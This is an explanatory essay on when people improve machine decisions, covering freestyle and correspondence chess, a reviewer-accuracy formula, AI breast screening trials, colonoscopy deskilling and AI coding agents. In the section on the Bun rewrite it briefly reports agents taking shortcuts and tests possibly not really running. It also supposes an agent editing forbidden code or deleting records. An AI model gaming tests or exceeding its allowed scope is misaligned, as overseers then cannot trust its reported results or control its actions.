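The first PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament, played online in 2005, let people enter with any mixture of players and computers, or with a computer alone. The favourite was Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer that entered in two versions, with 16 and 32 processors. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both went out early. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). Only one was a machine with no human help, and it lost badly to a grandmaster with a weaker computer. In one of their games, the machine's pawns got stuck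 on squares that shut in its own bishop. The grandmaster traded pieces until this weakness decided the game more than 20 moves later, much further ahead than engines of the time could calculate.

The remaining quarter-finalist won the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identifies the team as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers. Some grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points above them, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win a normal game. In the final they beat a grandmaster and his strong human partner, who also had computers, 2.5 to 1.5.

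They described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). For each move they usually picked up to three candidates, either from experience or because the engines agreed on them. They divided the analysis between them, and when one found something strong, they compared how the engines rated it. They had studied how each engine evaluated different kinds of position, so they had some idea when to distrust it.

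They also used information that wasn't on the board. Stephen had tried out one opening in hundreds of practice games. They knew from a database that their opponent didn't usually play the defence he had surprised them with in the first game of the final. Before the decisive game, they reasoned that he would therefore stick to its main line, and chose a move order to steer him into it. When he began spending two or three minutes on each move, they concluded that he hadn't prepared for the line. None of this required them to play chess as well as a grandmaster. They were good at managing engines, a separate skill that was apparently more valuable in 2005.

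### How the teams lost their lead

The lead that human-engine teams held over engines alone was already shrinking at the second tournament. Nickel reports in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that an entry running on Hydra came first, though it is unclear whether anybody helped it choose its moves. Vasik Rajlich, an International Master who had written the engine Rybka, came second playing with it, and Rybka alone came third. The games had been long enough for the engines, but the organisers reasonably planned to give players more time in the next tournament so that people could play "a more constructive role" against the unaided engines.

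ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that by June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing on its own had won the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament. But teams that included people won at least seven of the eight tournaments in the series, which ended in 2008. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* describes another team victory, in a field of 30, led by an English veteran of these events. In 2017, the year of Mindell's interview, an unaided engine won a large freestyle tournament and the best human-computer team came third.

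Mindell's "often" was therefore a fair summary of the previous 12 years, but it was going out of date when he said it. The tournament result suggests that the teams had lost the large advantage they held in 2005. It doesn't prove that they had become weaker than the engines, because luck affects a single tournament and the strongest teams may not have entered.

People also lost games that an engine wouldn't have lost. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, Ozymandia reviews a set of freestyle games and finds several in which a player typed in the wrong move. In another, a player who was short of time wrongly believed he had blundered and resigned in a position that was only slightly worse. Ozymandia removed such games before comparing the players, as engine testers do with games that crash. This makes sense for judging the quality of the analysis, but anyone asking what a person adds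 to a machine should keep these games, because a person who enters moves by hand will sometimes enter the wrong one.

### Nearly every game a draw

Correspondence chess gives people the best conditions for adding something to an engine's play. Players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use any engine they like. Its world championship finals go back to 1950, so they cover the shift from paper and pocket sets to modern software. The figures up to the 32nd final come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league.

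| World championship final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 74% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 93% |

Even these figures overstate how often one team now outplays another. In the 32nd final, a single player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Only 4 of the 120 games between the other players had a winner, according to a forum post titled *32nd ICCF WC statistics*.

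In November 2023, after the first 55 draws in the 33rd final, a member of a computer-chess forum guessed that the only win might come from somebody miscopying an engine's move. Williamson (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, replied that a player might also withdraw. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and 10 wins, and all 10 wins resulted from the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion. The 16 other finalists drew all 120 games they played against one another, and ten of them share the title. In August 2026, with 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final finished, Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, reported that every finished game had been a draw.

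A high draw rate does not by itself show that the people are contributing nothing, because better play produces more draws with or without computers. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) points out that three quarters of the games in the first world championship match, in 1886, had a winner, compared with less than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. Chess may well be a draw with perfect play, although nobody has proved it. If it is, a person could slightly improve an engine's moves without winning more games, because the opponent's moves were already good enough to draw.

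But the finalists differ in talent, effort and hardware. If any of these still made a real difference, one finalist should occasionally have beaten another. Whatever the people add has become too small to change a result.

Jon Edwards, the 32nd champion, disagrees in part. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023), he denies that he won because he had the best computers, and describes his new opening moves and long manoeuvres as "computer checked but human inspired". He gives good examples from before about 2020. In one game, the engines ranked highest a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn ending. He chose a different ending that he had worked out was winning, though the engines couldn't search far enough ahead to confirm it. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a move that other players and their engines had overlooked because it seems at first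 to lose a piece. Mindell's statement was therefore still partly true of correspondence chess that year.

Edwards also sees little left for the human player to add. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he says that engines built on neural networks, which learn to judge positions from examples, have changed everything. He won the championship with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. He thinks a player's main remaining hope is to manoeuvre for a very long time behind locked pawns. He tried this in the final with a four-step plan. By his count, it took 37 moves to get one enemy pawn to advance one square, and the next step would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The rules allow a draw after 50 such moves, so he changed plans, but the game was still drawn.

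People still play, though. Entries for the preliminary round rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026, although the 34th final had to start with 15 players because the organisers couldn't find 17 who were qualified and willing. Correspondence chess may remain a cooperative system for as long as people enjoy it. The prevalence of cooperative systems is therefore weak evidence of how well they perform, since a person can stay in a system for decades without improving its results.

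### What a reviewer has to achieve

Chess suggests that a person's contribution depends on how good the machine already is. Some simple arithmetic shows why.

Suppose that a machine answers questions and is right with probability *a*. A person reviews every answer and can change it. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the machine's errors, and spoils a share *f* of its right answers by changing them to wrong ones. The team is then right with probability

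*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*.

The left-hand term is the right answers that survive the review, and the other is the errors that the reviewer puts right. The team beats the machine if it gains more than it loses, so (1 − *a*)*d* must be larger than *af*. Rearranged, the condition is

*d* ÷ *f* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of a machine's errors and spoils 3 per cent of its right answers. If the machine is right 900 times in 1,000, the reviewer fixes 40 of its 100 errors and spoils 27 right answers, so the team gets 913 right. If the machine is right 990 times, the same reviewer fixes 4 of its 10 errors and spoils about 30 right answers, so the team gets about 964 right and the number of mistakes rises from 10 to about 36.

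| Machine alone | *d* ÷ *f* must exceed | Team with *d* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.856 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.913 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.942 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.964 |

This reviewer stops improving the result once the machine is right about 93 per cent of the time. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of its errors must spoil fewer than about one in 250 right answers to improve the result. A reviewer who catches every error must still spoil fewer than one in 99.

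The required ratio rises steeply, even if the reviewer is as careful as before, because a good machine leaves few errors to catch and many right answers to spoil. In Austin, a Waymo car had already stopped for a school bus when a Waymo agent said the bus wasn't active, which spoiled what the software had so far got right.

In practice, *d* and *f* will change as the machine improves. Reviewers who come to trust it will overrule it less often, so they will spoil fewer right answers but also catch fewer errors. The remaining errors will probably be harder to catch, because engineers tend to fix the obvious ones. So a reviewer tested with last year's software may do worse with this year's.

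The formula also shows why a second opinion isn't enough. If a reviewer who is right with probability *h* ignores the machine's answer and always has the last word, the team is also right with probability *h*, so it beats the machine only if the reviewer does. For the team to beat both the reviewer and the machine, the reviewer must be able to tell which of the two is more likely to be right in a particular case. Cramton and Stephen could do this with their engines in 2005.

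### What happened in 106 experiments

Researchers have run many experiments on such teams, mostly with tasks very different from chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers.

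The comparison across tasks with different scoring uses Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A *g* of −0.23 means the teams scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below whatever they were compared with.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
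| – in tasks with a fixed set of choices | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks that involve creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped the people, but on average the team did worse than the better of the two working alone. An experiment that doesn't test the AI alone can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion. For example, if a company gives its staff an AI tool and their results improve, it still doesn't know whether the staff are improving the tool's results. Studies in which AI helped people also seem more likely to be published, so the 0.64 may be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of publication bias in the comparison with the better of the two.

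The largest difference was between tasks that people did better than the AI and tasks that the AI did better. One research group asked people to identify birds in photographs and to spot fake hotel reviews, with and without help from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. People identified 81 per cent of the birds alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They judged 55 per cent of the reviews correctly alone, hardly better than guessing, and 69 per cent with the AI, which was less than the AI scored by itself.

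The reviewer formula applies to both tasks. For every 1,000 birds, the AI made 270 errors and the team got 170 more right answers than the AI, so people must have corrected at least 170 of the 270 errors, or 63 per cent. For every 1,000 reviews, people changed right answers to wrong ones at least 40 more times than they corrected errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This ability would have mattered in nearly all the systems they studied, because more than 95 per cent left the final decision to the person.

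If they are right, telling people how confident the AI is, or explaining its answer, should help those who can't judge for themselves. Researchers have worked hard on both, but across these experiments neither made a significant difference.

Results varied widely around the averages. The experiments used doctors, students and people hired online, and nearly all the differences between their results were too large to be due to chance. Comparing the combination with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone also sets the standard slightly too high, because the better one's lead is partly luck. Researchers choose tasks that suit a laboratory, which may not be the ones where people and AI work together best.

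The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. About 85 per cent of the results concern choosing among given options, and only 34 results concern creating something, such as a text or a picture, which is what many people now use AI for. The gain in creative tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although it was significantly better than the loss in the other tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues add that most studies of generative AI that measured performance did not test the AI alone. These averages are therefore a baseline, not an estimate of what teams achieve with the models of 2026. The pattern behind them suggests that where a newer model now outperforms the people who review it, a team that used to gain may now lose, unless the work is organised differently.

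### Ways to make the person useful again

The simplest change is to have the person review fewer cases. Suppose the machine that gets 990 of 1,000 cases right can flag 50 as doubtful, and 8 of its 10 errors are among them. Its accuracy on the flagged cases is only 84 per cent, so a reviewer with the same abilities as before is useful again. The reviewer corrects about 3 of the 8 errors and spoils about 1 of the 42 right answers. The total rises to about 992, whereas it fell to 964 when the reviewer checked every case.

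This depends on the machine detecting its own doubtful cases. In the example, two errors go through without review. The flagged cases may also be harder for people. If the reviewer spoils 10 per cent of the right answers among them instead of 3, the total is 989 and the review again does slight harm. A company therefore needs to test its reviewers on flagged cases, not on a random sample. Waymo's agents already review only flagged cases, and the school bus was one of them.

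Vaccaro and colleagues similarly recommend giving each partner the parts of a task that it does better, instead of having both make the whole decision. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance like this. In those three, the teams did a little better on average than the better partner alone (*g* = 0.22), but with so few experiments this could easily be chance.

Counting every error equally can also be misleading. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in fields such as radiology or bail decisions, a few rare errors can do far more harm than the rest, so a person who prevents those may be worth having even if the team makes more errors in total. In the example where the machine is 99 per cent accurate, the reviewer who checks everything corrects 4 errors and changes about 30 right answers to wrong ones. The review still reduces the total harm if each error corrected would have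 done more than about 7.4 times as much harm as each one introduced.

The fact that some errors are much worse than others can also count against human review. A car that waits behind an inactive school bus loses a minute or two, while a car that passes an active one might hit a child. The car in Austin was already waiting while the bus's status was uncertain, so asking a person could save a little time if the answer was right but could lead to a death if it was wrong. Anyone who defends human review by pointing to rare disasters should therefore show that reviewers prevent more of them than they cause.

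The formula also assumes that the right answer is settled in advance and that the machine has all the information it needs to find it. Chess nearly meets both conditions, because the aim never changes and both players can see the whole board, so people have unusually little to add. Even so, Cramton and Stephen had information about their opponent that their engines lacked, and Edwards chose an opening that one of his opponents had handled badly before. Such knowledge is much more common outside chess. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking a medicine, and a programmer may know what the customer meant by a badly written request. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that a person and an AI can do together but that one of them can't do alone, so their averages may miss some of the most useful teams.

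Having information that a machine lacks may not give a person a permanent role, because they can often pass it on. Once a doctor records that a patient has stopped taking a medicine, the software has that information too. Someone also has to decide what counts as a good result, however accurate the machine becomes, but they can often set that goal before the work starts and then leave. A robotaxi passenger chooses the destination, which no software could work out reliably, but takes no part in the driving.

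## Medical screening with AI

Two doctors look at each woman's images in breast screening, a practice that long predates AI. Researchers have tested AI for this task on hundreds of thousands of women, in much more realistic conditions than most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. But most of these trials compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't, so they rarely show how the AI would perform alone.

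### Two readers, and four uses for a machine

A screening mammogram is a set of X-ray images, normally two of each breast. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists, doctors who specialise in medical images, read each one. In Germany the two work independently, while in southern Sweden the second can see what the first concluded. Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests. Most of the women they recall do not have cancer.

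The second reading takes a lot of work for each extra cancer it finds. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that it finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 mammograms. Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for breast screening, says about 97 per cent of mammograms are normal. Many countries are also short of radiologists, so health services have good reason to want fewer readings.

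Software can help in four main ways.

| Use | What the software does | What radiologists still do |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | Highlights suspicious areas | Read every mammogram |
| Sorter | Scores each mammogram, which determines how many people read it | Read every mammogram once and the riskiest twice |
| Second reader | Gives a verdict in place of one radiologist | Read every mammogram once and settle disagreements |
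| Alone | Reports the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal | Read the rest |

The first three uses keep a radiologist involved in every mammogram, and programmes can combine them. In the last use, AI handles some cases without a person.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. It enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had the usual two readers without AI. For the other half, the trial used AI as both a sorter and a marker:

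1. A program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists read the images without the marks before turning them on.
4. For roughly the riskiest 1 per cent, the radiologists had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

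The first six rows of results below come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The last two come from the final report, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
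| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers in return for the reduced workload.

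There were 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The result therefore narrowly met the 20 per cent limit but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer reported the 12 per cent reduction as established, which overstates the evidence.

The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Many of the others would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, so it rises in either case.

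The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and AI did not increase the number of the least aggressive in situ cancers. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Longer follow-up should show whether earlier detection leads to fewer advanced cancers.

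### Which work disappeared

In the AI group, about 92 per cent of women had one reader instead of two, and the total number of readings fell by 44 per cent. Radiologists still did 53,043 first readings, about 4,200 second readings and about 4,000 in consensus meetings. They also made every decision to recall a woman, and the 83 extra women they recalled needed further examination. The trial counted readings rather than hours, so the time saved could be more or less than 44 per cent.

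The remaining radiologists often overruled the software. Of the 655 women in the riskiest group, they recalled only about 255 (38.9 per cent). Recalling the other 400 would have raised total recalls by more than a third. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should have the final decision. The figures do show that recalling everyone in that group would have been a bad rule, but a stricter threshold might have avoided some of the same false alarms without a radiologist.

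The radiologists also had to find cancers that the software had scored too low. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening. If the same was true in Sweden, about 44 of the 338 cancers were among the roughly 49,000 mammograms with a lower score or no score. A radiologist who read 5,000 of these would see four or five cancers. This is close to the monotonous monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not keep up, although a radiologist has to examine each image rather than wait for an alarm.

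The score may make those cancers harder to notice. Hernström and colleagues wanted it to produce a "beneficial bias", making radiologists less suspicious of low-risk images and more suspicious of high-risk ones. This should reduce false alarms among the low scores, but it also makes the radiologist a less independent check on those scores. Better software won't necessarily help with the cancers that people miss. The newer version in Norway gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5 per cent of interval cancers, about the same as the older version.

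MASAI used one AI system, one make of X-ray machine and 16 radiologists in a country that recalls few women for further tests, so other screening programmes may get different results.

### What other programmes found

MASAI had no group in which the software worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. An earlier Swedish study of 55,581 women, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to showing this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that one radiologist with AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

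However, "alone" meant that the software chose which mammograms went to a consensus meeting, and two radiologists then decided whom to recall. The AI replaced only the people who look for suspicious images. The radiologists' judgment is still important, given how many of the AI's alarms radiologists rejected in MASAI.

PRAIM, the largest study of AI in national screening, covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

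Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI, so the study was not randomised. If they used it more often for images that already worried them, the AI group would have contained more cancers whether or not the AI helped. The extra cancers were different from those in MASAI. Dr. Web's *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Ärzte?* reports that the most common in situ cancer rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. That accounts for more than half of the increase, so needless treatment is a greater concern than in MASAI. PRAIM is good evidence that AI can work in a large programme without increasing recalls, but MASAI is better evidence of what the AI contributes.

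### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the live video. This seems to help while the AI is on. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. But her own hospital found no improvement in a three-month trial of such a system and did not continue with it.

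Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how using AI affects doctors' performance when they work without it. Using AI might train doctors to notice more, or it might weaken their own skills. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

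In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before they began using AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to work without AI. According to Rogelberg (2025), the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the explanation.

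The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. The patients before and after were different, and it is unclear why the later ones were examined without AI. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which makes the fall more striking. But the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the searching. Shorter examinations during a busier winter could also have caused the fall.

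Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Doctors may therefore have missed mostly small growths. Three months seems very short for 28 years of skill to fade, so the doctors may instead have picked up a habit of waiting for the AI's highlights. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less over the video when the AI was on. A habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the study did not test whether the doctors recovered.

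This matters for any system that relies on a doctor to catch the AI's errors, because finding a growth that the AI has missed requires the same skill as working without it. Suppose the AI highlights 90 of every 100 growths and the doctor finds 60 per cent of the rest, so that together they find 96. If the doctor's own detection rate falls by a fifth, about as much as in Poland, they find about 95. The difference would be hard to notice while the AI was working, but if the AI failed, the doctor would find 48 of every 100 growths instead of 60.

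Radiologists in the MASAI trial had to read each image before seeing the AI's marks, which gave them regular practice. This resembles Bainbridge's advice to let operators control the process by hand for part of every shift.

### Reports that no radiologist reads

Regulators already allow some systems to interpret medical images without a clinician. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, a program that reports normal chest X-rays by itself. A radiologist reads every X-ray that the program can't classify as normal with high confidence.

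A hospital that buys ChestLink first runs it on old X-rays to find out how many the software could safely report. Oxipit says that ChestLink may automate 15 to 40 per cent of daily reporting. In a test in the Copenhagen region, described by AuntMinnie, it was confident about only 120 of the 429 X-rays that radiologists considered normal. Those 120 were 7.8 per cent of all the examinations, so people would still have been needed for more than nine in ten. Hospitals with many healthy patients will be able to automate a larger share.

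Sectra, a medical imaging company, bought Oxipit in April 2026. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* recommends the product for hospitals that already use it semi-autonomously and are ready to take normal X-rays off the radiologists' list. It is unclear how many hospitals have done so, and the product's certification does not show that any have.

On 2 September 2026, Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must still read each remaining mammogram. In the PRAIM study, the company's software classified 59.4 per cent of mammograms as normal. If the software reported that share alone, radiologists would do 59 per cent fewer readings with two of them reading each remaining mammogram, or about 80 per cent fewer with one, than if two radiologists read every mammogram. These figures exclude consensus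 meetings.

However, PRAIM did not test this arrangement, as The Next Web points out. Its radiologists still read the mammograms that the software classified as normal. The study therefore can't show how many cancers a programme would miss if nobody read those mammograms.

As a safeguard, a second Vara system monitors equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recalls at each site. If these go outside set limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara compares the software to an autopilot that handles the long, stable stretches of a flight. But airline pilots watch the autopilot during those stretches, whereas nobody looks at a mammogram that Vara's software has cleared, although people are on call for the site.

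The monitor could quickly detect unusual scores caused by a new X-ray machine. It would take much longer to detect a slight increase in missed cancers, because many would appear only when women developed symptoms months later. Returning to full reading would also suddenly require more staff. A site where one radiologist had been reading 41 of every 100 mammograms would need enough staff for 200 readings per 100. The mammograms could wait for a while, but not indefinitely if the programme no longer employed enough radiologists.

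### Who would allow it, and who objects

European programmes may now use Vara's software in this way, but whether they do depends on national guidelines, some of which forbid it. Vara says that programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". The AI Act's oversight duties for medical devices don't apply until August 2028, so they don't yet prevent this use.

American regulators have mostly dealt with tools that keep a radiologist in charge. Aidoc's First Read drafts reports on chest X-rays, and a radiologist gives final approval. According to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026), the FDA had not authorised any drafting tools of this kind by June, though some practices were using them in research studies. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess generative AI in medical devices. One idea was a test of competence modelled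 on how doctors train and qualify.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that they could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulators allowed it. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* describes his plan for breast screening, in which radiologists would see only the images that AI had flagged as abnormal. He expects major savings. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death".

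Katz's claim that AI is better than people at finding breast cancer goes beyond the evidence. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, gives a more mixed picture. In laboratory comparisons, one program did better than 61 per cent of 101 radiologists, but the other 39 per cent did at least as well as the program. Across several studies, AI performed about as well as people on images from ordinary screening programmes.

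Suhail is right that AI alone would miss cancers, but radiologists miss them too, so the question is whether AI alone would miss more. In MASAI, about 93 women developed interval cancers after two radiologists had read their mammograms without AI, though not all of those cancers would have been visible at screening. Futurism also cites a Stanford study in which general AI models did well on X-ray tests without seeing the X-rays. The study is a good reason to be careful with tools that write reports, but weak evidence about programs that have done well on real mammograms.

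Jean-Philippe Masson, president of a French radiologists' federation, objects to AI even as an assistant. Libertatea's *Inteligența Artificială îmbunătățește depistarea cancerului de sân* quotes him as saying that the tools are expensive and save no time, because radiologists have to correct them. The software may, for example, mistake crossing blood vessels for cancer. If he is right about the time, supporters of autonomous reading could use his argument, since saving time would require letting the software read some images without a human check.

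Other radiologists object on grounds of responsibility. NewsGhana's *Ghana Radiologists Reject Unsupervised AI Imaging Reports* reports that the country's radiologists' association has warned diagnostic centres to stop issuing AI reports without a licensed doctor's authorisation. The warning suggests that some centres may have started issuing such reports without waiting for a trial.

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists, but the number of radiologists in the United States has since grown, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). Supporters of permanent shared control can fairly cite this growth, but radiologists do much more than read normal screening images, so their number could keep growing even if they stopped reading those images altogether.

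People could stop reading normal mammograms fairly early, because software that is unsure can pass the image to a radiologist without harm in the meantime. This depends on the software being unsure when it is likely to be wrong, which only a trial can test. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial that will include 700,000 women at 30 sites, but the software will replace only the second reader, so even a very good result would not show whether the first reader is still necessary.

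## AI agents that write software and do research

An AI agent does a job with many steps, such as finding a fault in a program, changing the code and checking that the change works, whereas the software that reads mammograms makes one judgment per image. People's part in the agent's work is changing so fast that a figure from early 2026 could be badly out of date by that autumn.

### Where people enter the work

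An agent consists of a language model and a program that lets the model use tools. The model reads the task and writes a command, for example to search the code for a word. The program runs the command and returns the result to the model, which writes the next command. This loop continues until the model reports that the job is finished or somebody stops it.

Suppose that an online shop charges customers twice if they double-click the payment button. Fixing this with an agent might go as follows:

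1. A developer describes the fault and asks for a fix, perhaps adding that the agent must not touch the code for refunds.
2. The agent finds the function that takes payments and changes it.
3. Before running a command that could do damage, the agent asks the developer to approve it, unless the developer has given permission in advance.
4. The agent writes a test that clicks the button twice, and revises its change until the test passes. The developer can interrupt at any time, for instance on seeing it edit the refunds.
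5. The agent submits a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared code.
6. A colleague reviews the pull request and approves it or asks for changes. Another AI system may review it too.
7. Somebody merges it, and the change becomes part of the product.

A developer who types code and accepts the model's suggestions is acting. One who watches the agent and approves each command is supervising, and one who answers emails until the agent needs input is on call. Many developers move between these roles several times a day.

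A pull request does nothing until somebody merges it, so a reviewer can take a day to check it. This mostly removes the hurried takeovers that cause so much trouble in cars and aircraft. Reviewers still have to do the dull monitoring that worried Bainbridge, and agents produce far more to monitor. Reviewers also have the extra time only when the work can wait. An agent with access to a live database could delete customers' records while the developer is away.

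### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to free each piece of memory themselves. If they forget, the program slowly uses up memory, and if they free the same piece twice, it may crash. The Rust language catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. In May 2026, Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, which took 11 days from start to merge.

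*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how Sumner did the rewrite using a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is an interested party, but his account is unusually detailed about what was left for a person to do.

| Stage | What the agents did | What Sumner did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Wrote a translation guide and worked out how long each piece of data must stay in memory | Discussed the translation with Claude for about three hours, then read over the documents |
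| Trial | Translated 3 of the 1,448 files | Decided to start small |
| Translation | Wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute | Stopped the agents from undoing one another's work |
| Compiling | Fixed about 16,000 errors | Changed the instructions when agents took shortcuts |
| Testing | Fixed failures until every test passed on six platforms | Checked that the tests were really running |
| Merging | Nothing | Tried out the program and pressed the button |

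Sumner ran about 50 "workflows", each of which divided a stage of the work among many copies of Claude. As many as 64 copies worked at once. One copy wrote each change, and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewing copies saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, so that they would not simply accept that reasoning. One reviewing copy found code that had compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

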